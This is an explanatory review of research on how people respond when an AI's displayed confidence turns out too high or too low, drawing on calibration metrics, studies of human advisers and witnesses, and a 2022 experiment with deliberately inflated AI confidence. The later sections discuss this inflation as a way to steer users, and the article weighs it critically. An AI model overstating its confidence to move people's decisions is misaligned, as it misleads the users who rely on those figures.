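# How people react when they find that an AI's displayed confidence is too high or too low

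## How a confidence display can be found wrong

Many AI systems display an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right, as a percentage, a coloured bar or a phrase such as "fairly sure". A doctor reading a scan or a student checking a fact can use it to decide whether to accept the answer or look further. This works only if the estimate is roughly accurate, and often it is too high or too low. In recent years, psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments to learn whether people notice these errors, how much trust they withdraw, how long they stay wary, and whether they learn to read "90%" as 70%.

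The experiments draw on older research on human advisers. They share a few terms, but these do not always mean the same thing from one experiment to another.

### Calibration

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and the display reads 90% beside every answer. If 90 of the answers are right, the display is calibrated. If only 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 points, and if 97 are right, it is underconfident by 7 points. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) uses a general definition from earlier work on machine learning, which is that a fraction *p* of the answers with confidence *p* are right. Calibration is therefore a property of many answers taken together.

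Most displays vary from answer to answer, so researchers need a way to add up the gaps. The usual one is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into bins by displayed confidence, measures in each bin the distance between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages those distances, giving each bin a weight according to how many answers it holds:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

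Here *N* is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ the number in bin *m*, acc the share of them that are right and conf their average confidence. Take an AI with two levels of confidence:

| Displayed confidence | Answers | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 20 points |
| 50% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 10 points |

Each bin holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15.

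The formula ignores whether confidence is too high or too low. In the table, the high figures are too high and the low figures too low, and both add to the total. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports plain overconfidence, which is average confidence minus the share of right answers. For the table, this is 70% − 65%, or 5 points, because the two errors partly cancel. The ECE also depends on the bins. Putting all 200 answers into a single bin lowers it from 0.15 to 0.05. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten bins of equal width and warns that the choice affects the result, so ECE figures from different papers are hard to compare.

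### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A badly calibrated display can still be very useful if it has good discrimination, which is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the average level. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right and all carry 95% confidence, while the other 30 are wrong and all carry 85%. Average confidence is 92% but only 70% of the answers are right, and the ECE is 0.29, almost twice that of the table above. Yet anyone who works out that 95% means right and 85% means wrong will never accept a wrong answer. A common measure of discrimination, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Here it is 1, the highest possible value.

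Conversely, if 70 of the 100 answers were correct and the display read 70% beside every answer, its expected calibration error (ECE) would be zero, but it would not help anyone choose which answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this case to show that calibration does not guarantee discrimination.

A user could learn to correct for confidence that is too high or too low only if the display still discriminates between right and wrong answers. Raising every confidence value by the same amount leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the ranking of the answers stays the same (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense). Li and Steyvers (2026) used this fact in *Learning to Trust*, where they shifted an AI's confidence scores upwards for some participants and downwards for others but kept the gap between the scores of right and wrong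 answers the same. An ideal observer could tell right from wrong 97% of the time with either display, but the best cutoff moved from 50% for the unshifted display to 75% for the overconfident one and 25% for the underconfident one. Finding the new cutoff may be called mental recalibration.

### One error and a pattern of errors

If a display is calibrated, answers it marks as 90% confident should be wrong one time in ten. Over ten such answers, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so a single wrong answer at 90% does not show that the display is miscalibrated.

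A single error is weak evidence that a display is overconfident, and it takes many outcomes to tell an overconfident display from a calibrated one that had a run of errors by chance. A "90%" answer has a 0.1 probability of being wrong on a calibrated display and, say, 0.3 on an overconfident one, so seeing a wrong answer triples the odds that the display is overconfident. Each right answer multiplies those odds by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, so five right answers more than cancel one error.

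Several experiments nevertheless apply the word "miscalibrated" to single answers. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) sorts answers by whether they are right and whether the confidence is high, and calls an answer miscalibrated if it is wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The paper uses the word this way because users see answers one at a time and each kind of mismatch harms them differently. A wrong answer shown with high confidence may lead the user to accept something false, while a right answer shown with low confidence sends the user to look for information that was already on the screen.

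The design of that study makes the label better justified than it would be elsewhere. Among the ordinary answers, right ones carried between 45% and 85% confidence and wrong ones between 20% and 55%. Every answer above 55% was therefore right until the researchers inserted wrong answers at 70% to 100%, which broke a rule that participants had had the chance to learn. By the many-answer definition, though, the display was already underconfident on the ordinary answers, since its average confidence works out at about 57% and 70% of the answers were right. The main experiment also inserted five confidently wrong answers in a row. A calibrated display would produce such a run at those confidence levels about once in 13,000 tries, so participants who grew suspicious had good reason to.

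*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) also applies "calibrated" to single pieces of advice, in this case on logic puzzles. The display showed confidence as "high", "medium" or "low", so there was no percentage to compare with the share of right answers. Of the 20 pieces of advice, the paper counts eight as calibrated (right with high confidence or wrong with low) and seven as miscalibrated. The other five carried medium confidence. This is a reasonable way to study how a mismatch affects a decision. It is less useful for studying how people react to a biased display, because even a perfectly calibrated display will sometimes show high confidence in a wrong answer.

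### Why displays run too high or too low

Much of the error is an unintended result of training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that language models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after their first stage of training. The later stages, which teach them to follow instructions and give answers people like, harm calibration even where they raise accuracy. Most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Training a model to admit ignorance is the obvious remedy, but Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that this risks making it withhold things it knows. A developer may also deliberately choose an adjusted display, which departs from calibrated confidence to change how people use the AI. In 2022, researchers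 reported that inflated confidence improved decisions when users got no feedback.

Current models err in both directions. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, September 2026) reports results from a chart-reading quiz with 102 scored answers per model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol was right 97.1% of the time, with an average confidence of 97.9%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was right equally often, but its average confidence was 89.3%, making it underconfident by about 8 points. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro was right 84.3% of the time with an average confidence of 97.8%, making it overconfident by more than 13 points. The quiz was small and, for most of the models, easy. Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 and found overconfidence on hard tests and underconfidence on easy ones. A user who learns to subtract ten points from the displayed confidence during hard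 work may therefore be making the wrong correction when the work gets easier.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is what a user believes or reports about how dependable the AI is, while reliance is what the user does, such as adopting the AI's answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and argues that ratings of trust do not show whether people rely on an AI in the right cases. Someone may distrust a system but have to use it anyway, or think highly of one that merely tends to agree with them.

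Experience with an AI assistant can affect how people rate it without changing how much it persuades them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received no feedback dealt with assistants that were helpful, unhelpful or a mixture. How much the assistants persuaded participants did not change over the trials in any of the three groups, but participants' ratings somewhat reflected how helpful the assistants were.

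Researchers usually measure trust with rating scales. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used seven-point scales, with separate questions about the AI's predictions, its confidence scores and its overall capability. Separate questions are valuable because a biased display gives people good reason to doubt the scores but much less reason to doubt the predictions.

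Dhuliawala and colleagues used bets rather than self-reports to measure trust because, they argue, what participants report differs from what they do. Participants judged whether each AI answer was right and then bet up to 10 cents on that judgment. The researchers treat the size of the bet as a proxy for trust, but it is an imperfect one, since a participant who is certain that the AI is wrong can also bet the full 10 cents. The bet comes closer to measuring how well participants think they can tell whether the AI is right.

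The simplest measure of reliance is the adoption rate, which is how often a user switches to the AI's answer. It does not account for whether the AI was right. Other measures do this by separating over-reliance (following the AI when it is wrong) from under-reliance (rejecting it when it is right), which Li and colleagues call "misuse" and "disuse".

Even these counts can mislead if the experimenter does not know what the user thought beforehand. For example, a participant might mistake a photograph of Chicago for one of New York, see the AI make the same mistake, and keep that answer. A simple tally would count this as over-reliance, although the AI did not change the answer. In 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, participants therefore give a first answer before they see the AI's.

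### How users find out

The most direct way to discover that a confidence display is wrong is through outcome feedback, which tells the user after each decision whether the AI's answer was right. Li and Steyvers tested this feedback almost in isolation. Their participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw which colour the AI picked as the most numerous and how confident it was, and judged whether the AI was correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so looking harder could not help, and participants could learn what the confidence meant only from the message after each of the 50 trials. Because each message covers a single case, users have to compare many cases to work out whether the displayed confidence is accurate.

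People can learn immediately from a label that an AI's displayed confidence is too high or too low. In the second of two experiments by Li and colleagues, participants with an overconfident AI read that it was overconfident, with the example of a system that displays 90% confidence but is correct 70% of the time. They had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds and tick a box to confirm that they understood. They also received outcome feedback on ten practice tasks, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the label from that of the feedback.

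Without either kind of help, users can still compare the AI's answers with their own knowledge. This was the only route open in the first experiment by Li and colleagues, where participants named the city in a photograph, a task on which people working alone were right 65.1% of the time. How much such a comparison can reveal depends on how much the user knows. For a question with two possible answers, a user who is right with probability *a* and an adviser who is right with probability *b* will agree with probability

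$$ab+(1-a)(1-b)$$

provided that their errors are independent. A user who is right 70% of the time will agree with a 90%-accurate adviser on 66% of questions and with a 70%-accurate adviser on 58%. A difference of 20 points in accuracy has shrunk to 8 points in agreement, which is easy to miss over a few dozen questions.

People can judge an adviser's confidence partly by attending to how sure they are themselves, even without learning the right answers. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that a disagreement lowers a user's trust in an adviser a lot when the user is certain and only slightly when the user is guessing. They tested 46 volunteers on a task of comparing dots in two boxes, with recorded human voices as advisers, and gave feedback on each answer to only half of them. Even the half without feedback took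 more notice of advisers whose confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The paper calls this quality calibration, but it is discrimination, since all the advisers sounded confident equally often. Even users who judge their own certainty well can be misled when they and the adviser tend to make the same mistakes, because each shared error raises their trust in the adviser, and raises it more the more certain they were.

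## Before AI displays: confident advisers who turned out wrong

Psychologists studied overconfident advisers long before AI systems displayed percentages beside their answers. The advisers in their experiments were stock pickers, courtroom witnesses and people guessing strangers' weights. This work produced two rival hypotheses, and both carried over into research on AI displays.

The confidence heuristic is the idea that people treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, so they believe whoever sounds surest. The calibration hypothesis is that they do this only until they can check an adviser's results. After that, they care whether the adviser's confidence matched the results, and they find an overconfident adviser less credible than a modest one. The two hypotheses make different predictions only when people see outcomes, as regular users of an AI often do.

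### Why the surer adviser can look better

Price and Stone (2004) named the confidence heuristic in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*. In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three, and the advisers' confidence also affected how many correct calls students thought each had made.

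Both advisers were in fact right on 18 of 24 stocks, and the students received feedback. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) explain in *Cheap talk and credibility* that the two always predicted the same direction, but the overconfident one added 15 percentage points. If the moderate adviser gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, the overconfident one gave it 80%.

This could happen even if the students used the feedback, because they may have compared the advisers one stock at a time. Suppose both advisers are right on 18 of 24 stocks. The moderate adviser gives 75% every time, which matches that record, and the overconfident one gives 90%. On the 18 stocks they get right, 90% is closer to the outcome than 75%, so a student would see the overconfident adviser win 18 times and lose six. The losses are larger than the wins, and a standard measure, the average squared distance between forecast and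 outcome, favours the moderate adviser (0.19 against 0.21, where lower is better). But the gap is small, and a student counting wins would not see it.

Sah and colleagues suggest other reasons why the students did not punish overconfidence. The students made no forecasts of their own and apparently had no money at stake, so they may have given the results little attention. A 15-point gap may also have been too small for them to notice.

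### Witnesses who make a mistake

The main early evidence for the calibration hypothesis comes from mock testimony. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments. Jarrett (2007) describes them in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In one, 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either absolutely sure or openly uncertain. In half the versions, the witness also made an error, claiming that the thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said.

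Students found the sure witness more credible than the uncertain one when there was no error, but less credible when there was one. An uncertain prosecution witness who had made the error was as likely to lead to a guilty verdict as a sure witness who had made none. The experiment had only about 12 students per version, so it is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

In the other experiment, 103 participants read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an unsure one. At first they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unsure one more credible. The mistakes were unrelated to the accident, so participants must have used them to judge how far to believe the rest of the testimony.

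In these experiments, "calibration" means something closer to discrimination. Barbara Spellman, one of the researchers, described this work at a conference, and *Truth and Lies, Courts and Spies*, a report by the Association for Psychological Science (APS), gives the details. One source was confident about everything, while the other was less confident about some things, including the one it got wrong. People came to prefer the second source.

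### Good reasons for being wrong

In a follow-up, Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) concluded in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* that a source's credibility depends on whether its beliefs were justified. A confident witness who had made an error regained credibility when participants learned that the error was understandable.

Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, replicated this result online with 108 participants and added a mirror-image experiment with 109. Two witnesses to a car accident identified the same man as a passenger. Both were confident about the accident and the weather, but only one was confident about the passenger. Participants rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6 and chose which one to believe. They did this before any feedback, after learning whether the identification was right, and again after learning what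 the witnesses had been able to see.

In the replication both witnesses were wrong, but the passenger had an identical twin who was also a friend of the driver. In the added experiment both were right, but security footage showed that the passenger had his back turned, so neither witness could have seen his face.

| What participants knew | Confident witness | Unsure witness | Share believing the confident witness |
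|---|---|---|---|
| **Replication:** no feedback yet | 4.38 | 3.79 | 63% |
| Both witnesses were wrong | 2.67 | 4.10 | 22% |
| The passenger had a twin | 4.07 | 3.94 | 63% |
| **Added experiment:** no feedback yet | 4.42 | 4.03 | 65% |
| Both witnesses were right | 4.79 | 4.10 | 74% |
| Neither could have seen the face | 3.43 | 3.94 | 49% |

A single error lowered the confident witness's rating by 1.7 points. The explanation restored most but not all of the loss, whereas the 2008 experiment had found no lasting loss. The unsure witness's rating barely moved when an identification he had doubted turned out to be right.

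Such a large drop after one error is easier to justify for a witness who expresses certainty than for a display that reads 90%, because the witness allows no chance of being wrong.

### When checking costs something

The error is easy to notice in a courtroom transcript. Sah and colleagues tested how people judge an adviser over several answers, and what happens when they have to pay to find out the truth. Participants estimated people's weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. After a first estimate, each participant saw advice such as "65% confident" that the weight fell within a given ten-pound range, and could then revise. The researchers told participants that the adviser had seen a full-body picture, so they had good reason to listen.

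There were four fictional advisers. They were either right or wrong on all of the first five photographs, and their confidence was either high (95% on average) or low (30%). Participants rated the adviser's credibility at the end. The researchers measured influence separately, as the fraction of the distance to the advice that a participant moved:

$$\text{persuasiveness}=\frac{|\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}|}{|\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}|}$$

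Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, receives advice of 170 and settles on 165 has a score of 0.75.

The first study had 184 participants, all of whom learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs. Their credibility ratings fit the calibration hypothesis:

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser was right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Adviser was wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |

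Confidence raised trust ratings for advisers who were right and lowered them for those who were wrong, but it made no significant difference to how far participants followed the advice. Participants moved 84% of the way towards accurate advisers and 54% of the way towards inaccurate ones.

The study also suggests that the damage can persist. On five more photographs, the advice was always correct, but participants received no feedback and saw no confidence figures, so they had no way of knowing that it had improved. The results resembled those from the earlier photographs, with people whose adviser had been wrong before still making less use of the advice.

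The advisers in this study were much more badly calibrated than most AI displays. If an adviser's stated 95% confidence were accurate, five misses in a row would happen about once in 3.2 million tries. The modest adviser who was always right was also badly calibrated, since five hits in a row at 30% would happen about once in 400 tries. Participants had good evidence that both advisers were miscalibrated, but they penalized underconfidence only slightly, and in the second study the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

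The second study assigned 377 people to free feedback, no feedback or feedback they could buy. Before each of the five photographs, people in the last group could spend one lottery ticket to learn how accurate the advice was. This was expensive, since they could earn at most two tickets per photograph. The table shows how far participants moved towards the advice.

| Feedback | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
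|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 (no significant difference) |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |

With free feedback, how far people moved toward the advice depended on the adviser's accuracy, as in the first study. With no feedback, they moved almost all the way to the confident adviser's advice, whether it was right or wrong. When people could buy feedback, they behaved nearly the same as those who got none. Only 44% of that group bought any, and the group as a whole accepted 22% of the offers.

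They were also less likely to check confident advisers, who most needed checking. Only 35% of people with a confident adviser bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. Confidence had no effect on how far buyers moved (0.67 for confident advisers and 0.68 for unsure ones), but it had a large effect among people who bought nothing (0.83 and 0.42). Buyers may have been more careful to begin with, so buying feedback may not explain the difference.

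In the group that could buy feedback, the adviser's confidence affected how far people followed the advice but had no significant effect on how credible they rated the adviser. A survey of trust would therefore have missed the confidence heuristic.

Even when feedback is easy to get, judging calibration is harder than noticing whether someone sounds sure or has been right, because it requires comparing the two. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports four experiments in which children aged five and six used both confidence and accuracy to judge an informant, but only adults thought less of informants whose confidence did not match their accuracy.

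### Exposed overconfidence outside the witness box

Being found out does not always hurt an overconfident person. Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013), in *When Overconfidence Is Revealed to Others*, studied status within groups. Earlier work had found that confident people gained status whether or not their ability justified their confidence, but in settings where others were unlikely to discover their true ability. In the three new studies, group members did discover it, and they still viewed the overconfident people positively.

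This can be consistent with the courtroom experiments, because credibility and status need not be the same thing. People can like and admire a colleague whose estimates they have learned to discount. They may likewise keep a good opinion of an AI after they stop believing its confidence figures.

Other evidence suggests that people prefer underconfidence when they know the size of the error in advance. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Is Underconfidence Favored over Overconfidence?* (Thoma, 2013), participants solved visual puzzles for five minutes, and some then guessed how they ranked. Other participants chose between two people with the same true rank, knowing only how far each had over- or underestimated it. Because the ranks were equal, modesty could not indicate a better rank.

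In one version, the chooser decided which of the two would receive €5. When one person had guessed one rank too high and the other one rank too low, 65% of the 40 choosers chose the underconfident person. When both were off by two ranks, 87.5% did. The choice was hypothetical for 16 of the 40. In another version, 32 choosers bet on which of the two would do better in a second round. When the errors were one rank, 62.5% of the bets went to the underconfident person, a split that could be due to chance. When the errors were two ranks, 75% did. The published version, *Under- versus overconfidence* (2015), reports the same preference for underconfident people.

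Both people were equally likely to win, so the bets did not reflect a real difference. Choosers said they expected the underconfident person to try harder and the overconfident one to be complacent. They also liked modest people better. An AI that displays 60% when it is right 80% of the time will not try harder on the next question, so the first reason does not apply to it.

### Algorithms that make mistakes

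These advisers were all human. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey argued in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. A driver who picks a slow route thinks little of it, but may stop using a navigation system that makes the same error. This is the best-known work on how people react to a machine's errors, but it involved no confidence figures.

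They ran five studies with final samples of between 206 and 1,036 people. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers predicting how well applicants would do in a business degree. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes from the same data. Before choosing between the model's predictions and their own, about 90 participants saw how the model performed on 15 past applicants, a similar number saw their own performance, another group saw both, and a control group saw neither.

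Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on the model's forecasts or their own for ten new applicants, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. Across the studies, people who had seen the model perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even when they had watched it outperform the human. In one study the human alternative was another participant, so a preference for one's own judgment cannot fully explain the result.

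The paper is about what happens after people see an algorithm err, though researchers have often cited it as evidence that people avoid algorithms in general. It does not show that people misjudge how often the algorithm is wrong. One explanation, which Dietvorst and colleagues take from earlier writers, is that people want perfect forecasts. If people expect a machine to be nearly perfect, almost any track record will disappoint them. A confidence display might soften this reaction by warning users that some answers will be wrong. An overconfident display would give too little warning and might make the disappointment worse.

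The choice in these studies was also unusually rigid, since participants had to commit to one set of forecasts for all ten applicants. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper by the same three researchers, reports that people will use an algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Someone using an AI with a confidence display usually has more freedom, because they can accept one answer and reject the next. They may therefore react to errors by becoming more selective, without giving up on the system.

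### What carries over to AI

The research on human advisers gives fairly clear predictions for AI displays. Without feedback, higher displayed confidence should make people rely on an AI more, whether or not it is right. With clear and free feedback, an overconfident display should reduce trust, while an underconfident one should reduce it only a little. Reliance may depend mostly on how often the answers are right. Much of everyday use probably resembles the condition in which participants had to pay for feedback, because checking an answer takes time. If people behave as those participants did, they will check least when the displayed confidence is highest.

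The experiments provide less evidence about small errors. Those that found a penalty used witnesses who were certain or advisers who claimed 95% confidence and were always wrong. The 15-point exaggeration in Price and Stone's work brought no penalty, and many AI displays are off by about that much. Displays also vary from answer to answer, and according to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, advisers can appear more expert if they lower their average confidence but vary it more. People who think reflectively also rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones.

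People may not treat machines as they treat human advisers, partly because a person who exaggerates may be trying to mislead. People respond to that possibility separately from the odds. In experiments that Spellman described in the APS report, participants could take a certain prize or an 80% chance of a larger one. They were more reluctant to gamble when they heard that the source of the uncertainty was trying to deceive them than when it was merely ignorant. Most overconfidence in AI is an accident of training, so users may forgive it more easily. But in an adjusted display, a developer has inflated the figure on purpose, and users who discover this may well feel deceived.

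Human advisers can also be held accountable for their confidence. Pozzi and Mazzarella treat a confident statement as a commitment, in which the speaker invites others to believe the statement and puts a reputation at risk. This gives listeners a reason to take confidence seriously and to punish it when it proves unfounded. Economists have built laboratory games around advisers who manage their reputations in this way. An AI has no comparable stake in being believed, although the company that sells it does. If users see the AI's confidence figure as the output of a calculation, they may be less inclined to punish it and more inclined to correct for it.

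Users also rarely get an explanation for an AI's mistake, as participants did for the witnesses' mistakes. Learning about the identical twin restored most of the confident witness's credibility, because participants could see why an honest person would have been sure. A user who sees "95%" beside a wrong answer usually learns only that it was wrong, so they can't tell whether the mistake was reasonable or careless.

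## 2022: inflated AI confidence improves decisions when users get no feedback

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people who got no feedback made better decisions when an AI that was usually right overstated its confidence. This would be expected if such people follow whoever sounds surest. A developer who wants this benefit has to know how much trust users lose once they see that the figures are too high.

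### How little people used the advice

The experiment had four tasks, each with 32 two-choice questions. Participants identified the period of a painting or the US city in a photograph, judged whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, or guessed a person's income level from census data. They answered on a slider whose ends stood for the two answers and whose midpoint meant complete uncertainty. A marker then showed the AI's answer and confidence on the same slider, and participants could move their own pointer in response.

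The "AI" was the average answer of an earlier group of people who had worked without advice. This made it less confident on hard questions and roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.074. The researchers told participants that the advice was right about 80% of the time, but gave them no feedback on individual questions.

In the first round, 246 people saw the advice without any inflation. They used much less of it than they should have:

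| Task | People alone | AI alone | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 63.7% | 90.1% | 75.5% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 87.5% | 77.1% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% | 76.1% |
| Census | 70.1% | 78.1% | 73.6% |

Someone who copied every one of the AI's answers on the art task would have scored about 90%. Participants closed less than half of the gap between their unaided score and 90%. Across the tasks, about half of the time they did not move their pointer after seeing the AI's answer.

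The researchers used these responses, nearly 7,900 in all, to build a two-stage model of the user. The first stage predicts whether a person will move the pointer, using 12 inputs that include the person's own confidence, the AI's confidence, whether the two agree, and the person's age and education. The second stage predicts how far the person will move the pointer if they do. Both stages are small neural networks, and both did reasonably well on data kept out of their training. The first had an AUROC above 0.81, and the second accounted for 73% of the variation in how far people moved the pointer.

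With a model of the user in hand, the researchers could search for the display that would lead to the best final answers. For each question, the expected error is

$$(1-p)\,L(r_1,y)+p\,L(r_2,y)$$

where *p* is the predicted chance that the person moves, $r_1$ the first answer, $r_2$ the predicted answer after a move, and *y* the truth. Changing the displayed confidence changes both *p* and $r_2$. The error *L* is log loss, which penalizes a wrong answer more heavily the more confident it is, so the search rewarded well-placed confidence as well as accuracy.

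### The formula for the display

The search covered displays of one form:

$$g(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\mathrm{sign}(A)\,(\alpha|A|+\beta)}}$$

*A* is the AI's original confidence in log-odds, so a probability of 60% becomes ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. It is positive if the AI favours one answer and negative if it favours the other. The sign term ensures that the display never changes which answer the AI recommends. α controls how steeply displayed confidence rises with original confidence, and β sets the minimum displayed confidence. With α = 1 and β = 0, the displayed confidence equals the original.

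With both set to 1, the inflation raises a calibrated 60% to about 80%, because it adds 1 to the log-odds, taking them from 0.41 to 1.41.

| Calibrated confidence | Displayed confidence | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 74% | 23 points |
| 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| 75% | 89% | 14 points |
| 90% | 96% | 6 points |

Inflation shrinks the gap between a 60% answer and a 90% answer from 30 points to 16. The AUROC stays the same, and a user who knew the formula could undo the inflation. But users trying to learn from experience which answers to check would have a smaller difference to notice. The inflation is also greatest for the answers that are most often wrong, so outcome feedback would expose it soonest there.

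These values of α and β are illustrative. The fitted β was large, so the displayed confidence rises sharply as soon as the AI leans even slightly towards one answer. Vodrahalli and colleagues take this to mean that advice is of little use to people below a certain level of confidence.

### Results in the US and the UK

For the main test, the researchers recruited 50 new people in the US for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the inflated confidence. Inflated confidence improved people's final accuracy on nearly all tasks. The gains were larger on art and cities, where the AI was right about 90% and 87% of the time, than on sarcasm and census, where it was right 78% of the time.

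The researchers had fitted their formula to Americans. They then tested it in the UK, with 50 people on each of two tasks. With the inflated display, final accuracy was 8.5 points higher on the art task and 1.7 points higher on the cities task. The improvement was statistically significant when they combined the US and UK data (p = 0.009).

The gain depends heavily on the AI's accuracy, probably because inflated confidence pushes people towards wrong answers as well as right ones. If people and the AI make their errors independently, the AI is right in about 84% of their disagreements on the art task, but only 57% on the sarcasm task. Persuading someone to switch would therefore usually fix a mistake on the art task, while almost half of the extra switches on the sarcasm task would do harm. If the AI were less accurate than its users, most of the extra switches would be harmful.

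The experiment also found that people became more confident in correct answers, but this is weaker evidence of better judgment. The measure runs from −1 to 1, counting confidence as positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. A person who is right 80% of the time and puts the pointer halfway to the end on every question scores 0.30. Moving it three quarters of the way instead raises the score by 0.15, to 0.45, without changing any answers. The UK gain was almost the same, at 0.149.

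Participants may also have had little reason to think hard about the advice, because the bonus formula in the paper's appendix counts only their first answer, which they gave before seeing the advice.

A smaller experiment suggests that the inflated display worked mainly by pushing people towards the AI. The researchers gave 100 Americans the art task with one of four displays. Two of these showed the same confidence for every answer, equivalent to 75% or 97.5%, so they gave no sign of which answers were more likely to be right. After an adjustment for differences in people's first answers, advice raised accuracy by 19.0 points with the original display and 28.5 with the formula. The fixed displays did about as well as the formula, with gains of 26.5 and 29.1 points. Each group had only about 25 people and the unadjusted gains look quite different, so the ranking of the displays is uncertain.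 Still, hiding all information about which answers were doubtful did no visible harm. When the AI is right 90% of the time and the user less than 70%, that information rarely helps much.

### Why exaggeration can help

Vodrahalli and colleagues consider a hypothetical user who adopts the AI's answer only if its confidence exceeds the user's own by at least 10 points. If this user is 70% sure, they will reject a conflicting answer marked 75%, even though it is more likely to be right. If the display reads 81% instead, the user switches, and their chance of being right rises from 70% to 75%. By the same reasoning, a display that is too low would help someone who gives their own answer too little weight. Adjusting the display by the same formula for everyone can correct only the more common of these two mistakes.

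Later work supports the idea that people underuse good advice, and they seem to do so even when they get feedback. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had 1,501 people judge 30 factual statements each, with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The AI's displayed confidence was calibrated, participants knew this, and they saw the correct answer after every statement. They were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% if they had simply copied the AI. They were more accurate than the AI when it was unsure, but less accurate when it put the chance that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%.

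Agarwal and colleagues estimate that participants gave the AI's figures about the right weight but relied too much on their own information, so distrust of the AI was not the cause. Of the statements that participants called definitely true, 16% were false. An inflated display would therefore offset people's overconfidence in themselves with a second error. This could work for a while, but if users learned to discount the display, their overconfidence would remain.

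Vodrahalli and colleagues tested only lay people, but Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists also give AI predictions too little weight.

The fact-checking study also suggests an alternative that misleads nobody, which is to let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and leave the rest to people. The predicted accuracy is 75.1%, compared with 73.5% when people decide everything with the AI's help. Exaggeration may look more attractive where a person has to make the final decision and this alternative isn't possible, but it could also make people careless. The study's participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was at 50%. Inflated figures could not have this effect on Vodrahalli's participants, who had already answered before they saw any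 advice, but many everyday users see the AI's answer first.

### Later tests without feedback

The most similar later experiments changed the task, the confidence adjustment or both, so none is a direct replication. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) found no sign of a benefit from overconfidence. In that study, 50 people decided whether skin lesions were cancerous, with help from an AI that was right on 12 of 15 images. Some saw the AI's raw confidence, which averaged 88%, and others saw a calibrated version, which averaged 80%. Neither group got feedback, and the groups did not differ significantly in how they relied on the AI.

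This is weak evidence against the 2022 result. With only 50 people in four groups, the study could have missed even a large effect, and the raw figures were too high by accident, not deliberately inflated to change behaviour. In both groups, participants were no more likely to switch to the AI's answer when its confidence was higher. If people ignore the percentages, inflating them won't change their decisions. Confidence did affect switching in another group, which saw it as a count of cases out of 100.

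*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found that people deviated more from an AI's verdict when the AI was more confident, especially when it judged that someone was being deceptive. A formula fitted to paintings and street scenes may therefore fail on questions where one possible answer is an accusation.

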